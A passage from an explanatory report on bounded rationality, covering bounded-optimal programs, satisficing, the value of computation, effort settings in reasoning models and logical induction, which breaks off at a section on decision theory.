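The universal program also does well against programs on the same fast machine. When the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in a 10-second period, the universal program is worth about 0.55, and the best program designed for that deadline is worth about 0.58. Not knowing the deadline therefore lowers its value by only about 4%. It still needs either a signal to stop or a target quality set by the designer.

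Designers can also combine universal programs into larger ones, such as a program that interprets an image and passes the result to a planner. They then have to divide the available time among the parts. If the parts form a tree with a limited number of branches at each point, an algorithm can do this in time proportional to the size of the system.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the definition sets no limit on the constant *k*. A program still qualifies even if it needs a machine a billion times faster to perform as well as other programs. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless *k* were enormous.

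### Objections to designing by program

Choosing a program is a decision in which the options are the programs the machine can run and the probabilities come from the designer's beliefs about possible environments. The bounded-optimal program is therefore the designer's logically optimal output, and it may be as hard for the designer to find as the best action is for an agent.

Finding the best program may well be harder than finding the best move. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but the number of possible programs for the eight-megabyte computer has 20 million digits. Even the simple problem of ordering procedures can be hard. John Binder showed in 1994 that an algorithm that can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at one time after another needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

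One reply is that the designer has to find the program only once. A sorter that handles six letters a minute around the clock sorts over three million letters a year, so the 1.3 million steps of planning come to less than one step per letter. Russell also recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can solve the problem completely. These replies work for the mail sorter, but for chess and anything more complicated, Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal, and they expect good designs to come largely from learning.

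Bounded optimality also limits the agent's computation but not the designer's. For a single bet on the remote digit of π, a program that just prints the winning choice is bounded optimal, even though the designer can't tell which program that is. The standard is useful only when a program has to face too many different decisions to rely on a short list of memorised answers. Other theories approach the problem from the agent's side, by studying agents that learn from a long series of bets.

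#### The designer's beliefs

The best program also depends on the probabilities that the designer assigns to environments. Suppose the designer thinks the deadline will fall between 0 and 20 seconds. Running Slow alone then has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, and no sequence does better. If the deadline really falls between 0 and 10 seconds, Slow's expected value is only 0.21, compared with 0.25 for Medium. Running Medium and then Slow is optimal in both cases, but the designer would have no reason to prefer it without considering both.

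AIXI has the same weakness, since its actions depend on the universal machine that defines its prior. The consequences can be worse for a bounded-optimal program, because AIXI updates its prior as it observes the world, while a bounded-optimal program has only as much ability to learn as the designer's probabilities justified building in.

Designers can estimate some of what they need from data. Russell and Subramanian consider a learning algorithm that finds a procedure for each running time and estimates its quality. If each procedure is within ε of the best possible, and each estimate is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. For some types of procedure, this requires a manageable number of training examples. But the proof assumes that the designer knows the deadlines and that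 the environment stays the same, so the result offers little help in an open environment.

#### Other designers

The value of a program can depend on what other designers build. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality* describes two players preparing for a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each can use a basic program for $10,000 or an advanced one for $50,000. Suppose the advanced program always beats the basic one and equal programs split the prize.

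| First player's profit | Second player uses basic | Second player uses advanced |
|---|---|---|
| First player uses basic | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| First player uses advanced | $50,000 | $0 |

Each player earns $10,000 more with the advanced program, whatever the other does, so both buy it and earn nothing. They could have made $40,000 each if neither had bought it, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two players reason in exactly the same way, they face the old question of whether to treat their choices as linked.

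Designers can sometimes do better by choosing programs instead of actions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers programs that can read one another's files. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer can submit a program that cooperates if the other file is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both designers submit this program, each gets 2, and a designer who alone switches to a different one gets at most 1. Causal decision theory can recommend submitting such a program, because the choice of file physically affects what the other program does.

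Limited memory can have a similar effect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, unlimited agents defect in every round in any equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player is a machine with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds. They regard this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

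#### Good programs and bad actions

The philosopher David Thorstad discusses two paradoxes for theories of bounded rationality. One is a regress. If deciding how long to think is a decision, then so is deciding how long to think about that, and so on. The other is that it sometimes seems rational for a limited agent to act irrationally.

Bounded optimality stops the regress inside the agent. However many levels of deliberation a program has, they all run on the same machine and share its time, and the definition evaluates only the result. The regress can start again with the designer, who has to decide how long to spend looking for a better program, which Russell and Subramanian's definition doesn't cover.

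A well-designed mail sorter will sometimes put a letter in the wrong bin because it had time to run only its quickest network. One response, which Thorstad calls "the way of indirection", is to count behaviour as rational whenever a rational process produced it. Thorstad rejects this and argues for assessing the process and the behaviour separately, as this report does. The sorter's choice of bin was not the logically optimal output, because the image of the postcode determined the right bin, but its program may still have been the best one for the machine.

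Foster proposes a looser test for AI agents, based on the economist Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. An agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had. This test is easier to apply to a single decision than bounded optimality, but someone still has to define what counts as reasonable. Simon suggested stopping at the first option that reaches a preset level. Russell and Subramanian object that this rule describes many real decision-makers without providing a general way to design good ones.

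### People as bounded-optimal agents

Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain human behaviour. People often depart from expected utility theory in experiments, but an essay published by Edge suggests that the theory may be the wrong standard for them because no real agent can meet it. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) developed a framework for such explanations, in which researchers work out what behaviour would be best for a mind with particular limits on how it processes information.

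Russell remarks that, with enough assumptions, one can show that people's apparent mistakes come from a program well designed for human hardware. A theorist who can freely adjust the assumed hardware could explain almost any mistake this way, so the hardware limits in these explanations need support from other experiments.

### Agents that improve their own programs

Russell and Subramanian assumed that learning happens outside the agent. They did not resolve the case where the agent itself learns but is too small to hold a single program that stays good. They expected such an agent to have to rewrite itself as its program became obsolete.

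*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) studies work-bounded agents, which can do this. Such an agent has a fixed machine and a changing stored state, which may contain programs, learned parameters and unfinished computations. It has a limited work budget, and everything it does counts against that budget, including reading observations, updating beliefs and choosing what to compute next. The agent can use some of the budget to build tools that reduce the work needed for later decisions. A chess engine, for example, can build a table of endgames once and consult it in every game.

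Sunehag separates the work of using a good program from the work of obtaining it. One example is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, then becomes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. To find a cell's value after 1,024 steps, a program that simulates the row needs 524,800 updates. Because 1,024 is a power of two, a better program can instead add the starting values of that cell and the cell 1,024 places to its right, then check whether the total is odd. This takes about a thousand moves along the row. The better program is also short, but an agent that doesn't have it must work to discover it and verify that it is correct.

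Sunehag gives a search that is certain to find the best short routine for a fixed set of training tasks:

1. List every piece of code up to a chosen length.
2. Run each piece on every task, alternating its steps with those of a slow method that tries all possible answers. The slow method guarantees that the run ends even if the code never halts.
3. Check any answer that the code produces before accepting it.
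4. Add up all the work, including the checks, and keep the code with the lowest total.

The slow method on its own is one of the candidates, so the selected candidate never does more work than the slow method on the training tasks. This search, like the one in AIXItl, is finite but takes a lot of computation. With a maximum length of 30 bits, it has to test about two billion candidates on every task.

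The checks also limit what the search can reward. In the cell example, checking an answer by simulation takes as much work as finding it that way, so the shortcut would save nothing unless the agent could prove it is always correct. A routine that saves work on the training tasks may save none on later ones, so the agent's choice of training tasks matters in much the same way as a designer's choice of probabilities for the environments.

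## Deciding how long to deliberate

The designer of the mail sorter could set its running times in advance, given good estimates of how often letters arrived and how accurate each network was. Most agents have to judge for themselves when to stop thinking and act. A satisficing agent stops at the first option that meets a set standard, while an agent with Good's type II rationality maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by thinking.

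### Satisficing and type II rationality

Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price. The seller can take the first offer that reaches it, without knowing how many offers will come or how likely a better one is. Simon called this kind of threshold an aspiration level. He expected it to rise when acceptable options were easy to find and to fall when they were hard to find.

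Suppose a seller receives one offer each week, equally likely to be anything from $200,000 to $300,000, and each week on the market costs $2,000. The table shows how the seller would do on average with different standards for accepting an offer.

| Lowest acceptable price | Weeks on the market | Sale price | Sale price minus waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
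| $250,000 | 2 | $275,000 | $271,000 |
| $280,000 | 5 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| $295,000 | 20 | $297,500 | $257,500 |

A satisficing seller may use any of these standards, but a type II seller has to use $280,000. If the seller already has an offer of exactly that amount, waiting another week gives a 0.2 chance of a better one, which would be $10,000 higher on average. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $2,000, the same as the cost. The seller does better on average by refusing any lower offer and accepting any higher one.

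A satisficer who happened to choose $280,000 would behave the same way but would need to know much less. In the economist George Stigler's theory of search, a buyer keeps looking until the cost of more search equals its expected return. Simon objected in his Nobel lecture (1978) that people would have to estimate those costs and returns in situations that are already too complex for them to optimise. To calculate the $280,000, for instance, the house seller needs the probability of every possible offer. If nobody will pay more than $260,000, a seller who sticks to the calculated figure will never sell, while Simon's seller will lower the standard after some weeks without an acceptable offer.

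However, satisficing provides no method for choosing the initial standard, and a poor choice can be expensive. The seller who holds out for $295,000 ends up with $22,500 less than the type II seller.

### The value of a computation

An agent can value thinking much as the house seller values waiting for new evidence, even though thinking brings no new evidence. Suppose a builder has to choose between two jobs. Job A is worth 10. Job B is worth either 14 or 4, which seem equally likely to the builder. The true figure follows from a long contract that the builder has but hasn't worked through.

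1. Without working through the contract, job B is worth 9 on average, so the builder takes job A and gets 10.
2. If the builder works through it and finds that job B is worth 14, the builder takes B. If job B is worth 4, the builder takes A and gets 10. The average is 12.
3. The work therefore adds 2, and it pays only if it costs less than that.

In general, the net value of a computation *c* is

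$$V(c) = E\Big[\max_a EU_c(a)\Big] - \max_a EU(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where *EU*_c(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* once the agent has the result of *c*.

If working through the contract would cost 3, a type II builder skips that work and takes job A. There is then an even chance that job B was the logically optimal output, because the builder's papers determine what job B is worth. The sensible action may therefore not be the logically optimal one, as with the sure 0.6 in the bet on a digit of π.

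A computation is worth nothing if no result could change the choice. If job B could be worth at most 9.5, the builder should take A without reading further. A difficult calculation can also be nearly worthless when the options are close. If job B is worth either 10.1 or 9.9, learning the correct value adds only 0.05, however hard the contract is to understand.

A rough computation may have a higher net value than an exact one. Suppose that skimming the contract gives the right answer 80% of the time. A favourable result raises the expected value of job B to 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 6. Skimming is therefore worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 − 10 = 1. If skimming costs 0.2 and a full reading costs 1.5, the builder nets 0.8 by skimming and 0.5 by reading in full.

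### Anytime algorithms and stopping rules

Many computations can stop at more than one point. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and improves it for as long as it runs. Programs that search for short tours often work this way, starting with any complete tour and looking for changes that shorten it.

A stopping rule determines when to interrupt such a program. Suppose a courier's planning software starts with a delivery route that takes 40 minutes longer than the best one, and each minute of computing halves the excess. The courier can't leave until the software stops.

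| Minutes of planning | Excess driving time | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 6.625 |

A courier's fifth minute of planning saves 1.25 minutes of driving, but a sixth would save only 0.625, less than the minute it takes. The courier should therefore leave after five minutes, with a route that is probably not the best.

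This calculation uses a performance profile, a record of how quickly answers of this kind usually improve. Sometimes a program can do better by measuring its own progress. In the search for the shortest tour of Sweden, for example, researchers soon knew that the one they had found was within 0.008% of the best possible length. A delivery company would have stopped there, but more computing was still worthwhile for the researchers because they wanted a proof of optimality.

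Russell and Subramanian's universal program is also an anytime algorithm, built from procedures that each need a fixed amount of time.

Ordinary operating systems have no stopping rule of this kind. Foster points out that they can shut a program down or limit its memory, but cannot represent the value of letting it keep running. He argues that AI agents need resource budgets tied to their goals.

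### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so type II rationality leads to the regress that Thorstad discusses, in which every decision about how long to think requires another.

The regress sometimes adds little computation. If each decision about thinking takes a tenth as much computation as the thinking it concerns, the infinite series adds only about 11% to the original amount. But if each takes as much as the one below it, the total is infinite. And no real machine can carry out infinitely many steps, however small they are.

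Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991) addresses the problem by treating each further level of deliberation as an addition to the agent's set of options. It gives conditions under which this process reaches a point where another level would add nothing new. A theorist can then describe the agent as choosing optimally from one very large set. This shows that an optimal amount of thought can be a coherent idea, but it doesn't give the agent a practical way to find that amount.

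In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), the economist John Conlisk argued that a model that includes the time and effort spent on every decision about how to decide creates an endless series of problems. He concluded that economists have to cut the series off at some level and assume that people there follow a rule of thumb or adapt from experience.

Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) applies the same idea to computer programs. Their programs treat computations as actions and pick the one with the highest estimated value. The estimates have to be quick, and the programs don't deliberate about how to make them. To keep the estimates simple, Russell and Wefald often assume that the agent will act immediately after one more computation.

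This short-sighted assumption can make a program stop too soon. Suppose each skim of the contract is right only 60% of the time. A favourable result raises the expected value of job B from 9 to exactly 10, which is no better than job A, so one skim alone is worth nothing. But two independent skims that both favour B raise its expected value to about 10.92. This happens with probability 0.26, so the pair is worth 0.24. If each skim costs 0.05, the builder should start skimming, but a program that looks only one computation ahead would not.

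There are at least two other ways to avoid the regress. One is a fixed rule, such as a chess program that spends one fortieth of its remaining time on each move. The rule takes almost no computation, but the program spends as long on an obvious recapture as on a difficult sacrifice. The other is a learned rule, which an agent or its designer finds by trying different amounts of thought on many past problems. Most of the computation for deciding how long to deliberate then happens during training, and every later decision can use the result. Learned rules work well only if new problems resemble the old ones.

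One of these rules can be better than another even if none is optimal. An outside observer can compare their average results, as bounded optimality does for whole programs.

### The information-cost model

Another approach doesn't specify the agent's computations at all. It assumes that the agent has a default, which is the probability of taking each action out of habit, and that the agent pays to depart from it. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, derives the best choice probabilities for such an agent. Let *p*₀ be the default and *p* the probabilities the agent adopts. The agent maximises

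$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called relative entropy, is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as *p* moves away from it. A large β means that departing from the default is cheap. The solution is

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

The agent follows its default as β approaches zero and becomes certain to take the action with the highest utility as β grows without limit.

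Suppose a commuter takes the bus 80% of the time by habit, although the bus is worth 9 and cycling is worth 10.

| β | Probability of cycling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.9998 |

An agent can produce these probabilities by a process much like satisficing. It picks an action at random according to its default, then accepts it with probability *e*^(β(*U* − 10)), where 10 is the best available utility. If it rejects the action, it picks again. When β is 2, the commuter accepts cycling every time it is picked and the bus about 14% of the time it is picked, and needs 3.2 picks on average. The average is one pick when β is zero and about five when β is very large, so better choices take more picks. The agent must also know the best available utility, or at least an upper limit on it.

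Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, connect the model to anytime algorithms. As β increases, the probabilities follow a path from the default to the best action, and every point on the path is the best trade-off between utility and information cost. A decision-maker could follow this path and stop when its resources ran out.

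However, the amount of information in an answer is a poor guide to how much computing it takes. Gottwald and Braun compare two ways of finding an item in a list of 1,024. Checking one item at a time takes about 500 steps on average, but if the list is in order, the searcher can discard half at each step and finish in 10. Both methods provide the same 10 bits of information. The difference in computing is far larger for the binary digits of π, since the 10¹⁰⁰th takes vastly more work to find than the tenth, though each is worth one bit. Gottwald and Braun therefore present the model as a baseline for cases without constraints from a particular process.

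The model also shows that one can infer little from orderly behaviour. Economists often treat a certain symmetry in how shoppers respond to prices as a sign that the shoppers maximise utility. Bhandari proves that shoppers who follow the exponential formula show this symmetry at every finite β, even if an arbitrary function replaces their preferences.

### How people plan when looking ahead costs something

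Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people make good use of limited mental resources. Benthall and Lujan (2026) explain in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that it puts a penalty for using these resources directly into the agent's utility function. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to know what people are thinking about and how much of these resources each thought uses, which they can't normally observe.

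Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources*, got around this by using mouse clicks to stand for thoughts. In four experiments, people planned routes on a map where every location hid a gain or a loss. They could click on a location to reveal what it hid, but they paid a fee for each click. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* compares a click to thinking about one place while planning a road trip.

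Suppose each of two routes passes a location worth +1 or −1 and ends at one worth +10 or −10, and clicking to reveal a location costs 1. Revealing the end of one route is worth 5, because the player can take that route if it ends in a gain and otherwise take the other, which is worth 0 on average. Revealing a nearby location is worth 0.5. An optimal planner would therefore reveal one end and then stop, whatever it shows. If the large amounts were near the start instead, it would look there first.

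Callaway and colleagues calculated the optimal strategy for their tasks and compared it with people's clicks. People changed how they planned broadly as the optimal model predicted, and no single rule of thumb explained their behaviour as well. They also departed from the model systematically, which the researchers suggest might result from mental effort that it leaves out. That may be right, but it needs support from separate experiments, as do other assumed limits on the mind. The fee also gives people an explicit price for each step of planning, which they lack when they plan in their heads.

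*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* avoids artificial fees by studying ordinary games. It reports that players think longer in positions where more planning does more to improve the move. It also notes that some models of human planning give the agent "oracle" knowledge of how each computation will change its estimates. These models avoid the regress by assuming knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to compute.

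Some evidence conflicts with resource rationality. In *Irrational Time Allocation in Decision-Making* (2016), Oud and colleagues found that people spent too long choosing between options of similar value, where they had little to gain from more thought, and earned more when the experimenters limited their time.

### How much language models think

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. The length of this reasoning can be measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many models have an effort setting that changes it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers create these settings. Qwen3 enforces a token limit by interrupting the reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalised the model during training for exceeding a token limit. Inkling's developers penalised it for every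 token, by an amount linked to the effort setting.

Inkling's training comes close to Good's standard. If a correct answer added 1 to the reward and each token subtracted 0.0001, writing another 1,000 tokens would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1. A model trained this way learns a stopping rule.

#### Matching effort to difficulty

Some evidence suggests that models write more when a problem is harder. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The correlation averaged 0.57 within the seven types of task and was 0.97 across them. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two of OpenAI's open models on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and barely changed with the effort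 setting. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as adding two numbers versus three, the models wrote more on the harder ones.

The effort setting had little influence on how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that training determines how the models divide their effort among problems.

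These correlations don't show that the models think for the right length of time. A model that wrote ten times too much on every problem would have the same correlation with human times, because Hu and Wang compare logarithms. A harder problem also isn't always worth more thought, because some are too hard to solve with any practical amount of it. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a model thinking for too long. Asked whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B wrote 853 tokens, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, wrote 13.

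#### Choosing an effort setting

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of excess effort by running eight models at different effort settings on mathematics, science questions, and two sets of tasks in which the model works as an agent on a computer. They compared costs on the tasks a model had solved at every setting, where extra effort couldn't have improved the result. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it took 28.4 steps instead of 14.7.

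A user who pays for high effort and gets a correct answer can't tell whether low effort would have been enough, so it is hard to learn a good rule from experience. When Sun and colleagues let the models pick an effort setting from the task description, the results were not consistently better than picking at random.

A much simpler rule did better: try the lowest setting first, check the answer, and retry at the highest setting only if the check fails. If a low-effort attempt uses *l* units of compute, a high-effort one uses *h*, and the low-effort attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the expected compute is *l* + (1 − *q*)*h*. This is less than *h* whenever *q* is greater than *l*/*h*. For example, if a low-effort attempt uses a fifth as much compute as a high-effort one, the rule saves compute on average when low-effort attempts succeed more than a fifth of the time.

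In the experiments, this rule solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, for every model and every set of tasks. The median saving was 25.3% on mathematics and 41.5% on science questions. For GPT-5.6-sol on one of the agent benchmarks, success rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while cost fell by 17.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the rule allows a second attempt after a failure. The rule also needs a reliable check, which is available for a program with tests but not for most decisions.

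The user's time can matter more than the bill. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6-terra. The check-and-retry rule reduced the bill by 4.8% and the total cost by 19.5% compared with always using a very high setting.

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, tested a similar rule for how much an agent should read before editing software. The agent estimates which files it needs, makes the smallest edit that might work, and reads more only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, the rule succeeded every time and cost 85% less than gathering as much information as possible first. It cost 16% less than a stronger method that already adjusted how much it retrieved. The simulation assumed the agent could always make the edit once it had the right files, so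 it tested only the decision about how much to read.

*When2Think* (2026) describes an "efficiency tax", in which methods that save computation cut effort too far and lose accuracy on the hardest problems. *DyCon* (2026) proposes that models estimate difficulty before or during their reasoning and adjust their effort as they go. Estimating partway through has the advantage that the model can use what it has already found, not just the task description.

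#### When more thought costs less

Thinking less at each step doesn't always lower the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize ran the model at six effort settings with two kinds of supporting software. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning.

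| Effort | Score, notes only | Cost, notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

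With either version, the maximum setting was the cheapest. A likely reason is that a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves, and it has to process its growing record of the game at every move. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they switched reasoning off. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, running without reasoning took 21.5 steps, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

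Preserving earlier reasoning made a bigger difference than any change in effort. On games that the model solved both with and without its earlier reasoning, it used 49% fewer tokens when it could reuse that reasoning. The value of a computation can therefore include the later computation it saves, which a stopping rule that considers only the next action would miss.

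## Acting on mathematical facts that have not been computed

The builder choosing between two jobs thought job B was equally likely to be worth 14 or 4, although the contract already determined which. Standard probability theory doesn't allow probabilities like these, but an agent needs them to judge whether a computation is worth running and to choose an action when it has to act before the computation ends.

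### Why the standard rules don't help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd decimal digit of π as an example. Suppose it is a 7. In standard logic, a mathematical truth follows from any statement, so "the digit is a 7" follows from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the rules of probability, a conclusion is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a consistent reasoner must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of 0.

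I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Hacking's relaxed theory covers only the implications a reasoner knows about. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't determine what probability to assign before the reasoner knows the relevant implications. The theory would let a reasoner who knew nothing about the digit assign a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 to its being a 7.

The usual defence of the probability rules doesn't help either. It is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can offer such bets to anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues conclude in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that only a logically omniscient reasoner could avoid every Dutch book, so limited reasoners need a weaker test.

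Mathematicians make rough judgements of this kind. MacFie quotes an example from Kurt Gödel, the statement that for every *n* there is a digit other than 0 between the *n*th and *n*²th digits of π. Gödel thought its probability approached 1 as one checked larger values of *n*. The philosopher George Boolos asked at which *n* it would pass 0.999, but Gödel had given no rule for working that out.

### Estimates for a family of questions

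Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet on a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend says the number is not prime and offers you odds of 10 to 1. You can't factorise it in your head, but you can estimate:

1. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime.
2. This one is odd, which doubles the chance.
3. It isn't divisible by 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/2, or by 5, which multiplies it by 5/4.
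4. The result is about 22%.

For a stake of $1, the bet's expected value is 0.22 × $10 − 0.78 × $1 = $1.42, so you should accept. You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099. Declining is the logically optimal output, but 22% is a good estimate for someone limited to mental arithmetic.

Kosoy defines a good estimate by its average error over a family of questions. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the answer to question *x* is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program *P* is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program *Q*,

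$$E\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \le E\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon$$

where ε becomes negligible as the questions get larger. If 22% of the numbers in a family are prime and nothing else helps to tell them apart, always answering 0.22 gives an average squared error of 0.17. Always answering 0 gives 0.22, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The 22% wouldn't be optimal for a computer, which can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time and should answer 0 or 1.

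Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under certain conditions, about 70% of the questions to which they give 0.7 have the answer yes, and their estimates for mutually exclusive statements add up correctly. Kosoy also proves that versions of them exist for any family of questions if the program may use a short string of advice. That advice can contain the best short program, but someone still has to find it.

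An estimator needs no such help if it can efficiently generate questions together with their answers. For example, it can multiply two random primes and ask whether the smaller factor of the product ends in 3. It can then generate many practice questions, run every short program on them and use the program with the smallest error.

This approach suits bets that somebody can settle in a known amount of time. Kosoy is more doubtful about giving a probability to a statement like "there are no odd perfect numbers", which might have no proof and which no amount of checking could confirm.

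### Prices on unproved statements

Logical induction gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including conjectures like that one. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. The prices change daily while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. On day *n*, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most *n* characters.

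A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell, with a running time on day *n* that grows at most polynomially with *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. A gain or loss is possible if the trader's shares would produce it under some assignment of truth values that the proved sentences haven't yet ruled out. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

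A market that always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents is not a logical inductor. Suppose the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has at most $4.50 at risk before then. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $50 ahead on day 100.

Traders can also profit without finding out which sentences are true. If the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Together the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved individually.

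Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces suitable prices:

1. List all polynomial-time traders, and on day *n* consider the first *n*.
2. Scale down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a fixed budget. Do this for a range of budgets.
3. Add up the orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets.
4. Search for prices at which the combined order can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences are true.

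The tiny amounts add up to a finite total, so the combination never exploits the market. If any single trader exploited the market, the combination would too, so no trader exploits it.

Step 4 could fail if the definition let traders react abruptly to prices. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents it is true and worth $1, so traders should buy, but at 50 cents or more it is false and worthless, so they should sell. A trader who switched suddenly from buying to selling would have no price at which it did neither. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

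### What the prices guarantee

Every price converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy at the lows and sell at the highs, gaining more than 20 cents each time. In the limit, provable sentences cost $1, refutable sentences cost $0, and sentences that the axioms leave open cost something strictly in between. These limiting prices obey the rules of probability.

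A program that waited for proofs could also get the provable sentences right eventually, but a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to confirm it for input *n* is to run the program, which takes longer and longer as *n* grows. From some day onwards, the inductor is nearly certain on day *n* that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*, however long the run would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

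If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor also learns to price "the *n*th digit is a 7" at about 10 cents for large *n*. Its prices can still look badly wrong for long stretches. For example, a list of statements might come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, with each group either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is right for each new group, but after a large group turns out true, most of the statements priced at 50 cents so far will have been true.

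These results concern the long run, and no program can calculate how long that is. If one could, it could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general. One would search for a proof of the sentence while checking whether its price is still too low on a day by which it would be close to $1 if the sentence were provable. One of these checks would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1.

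The algorithm is also too slow for practical use. To limit a trader's losses, it has to check every relevant assignment of truth values, and 50 independent sentences have about 10¹⁵ of them. A user also cannot direct it to work on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, because it has no mechanism for choosing where to spend computation. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical standard that practical methods might imitate, although a logical inductor is computable and Solomonoff's predictor is not.

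### Why good prices don't produce good actions

An agent could use the prices to calculate the expected utility of each action and take the action with the highest. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this can fail in the five-and-ten problem too.

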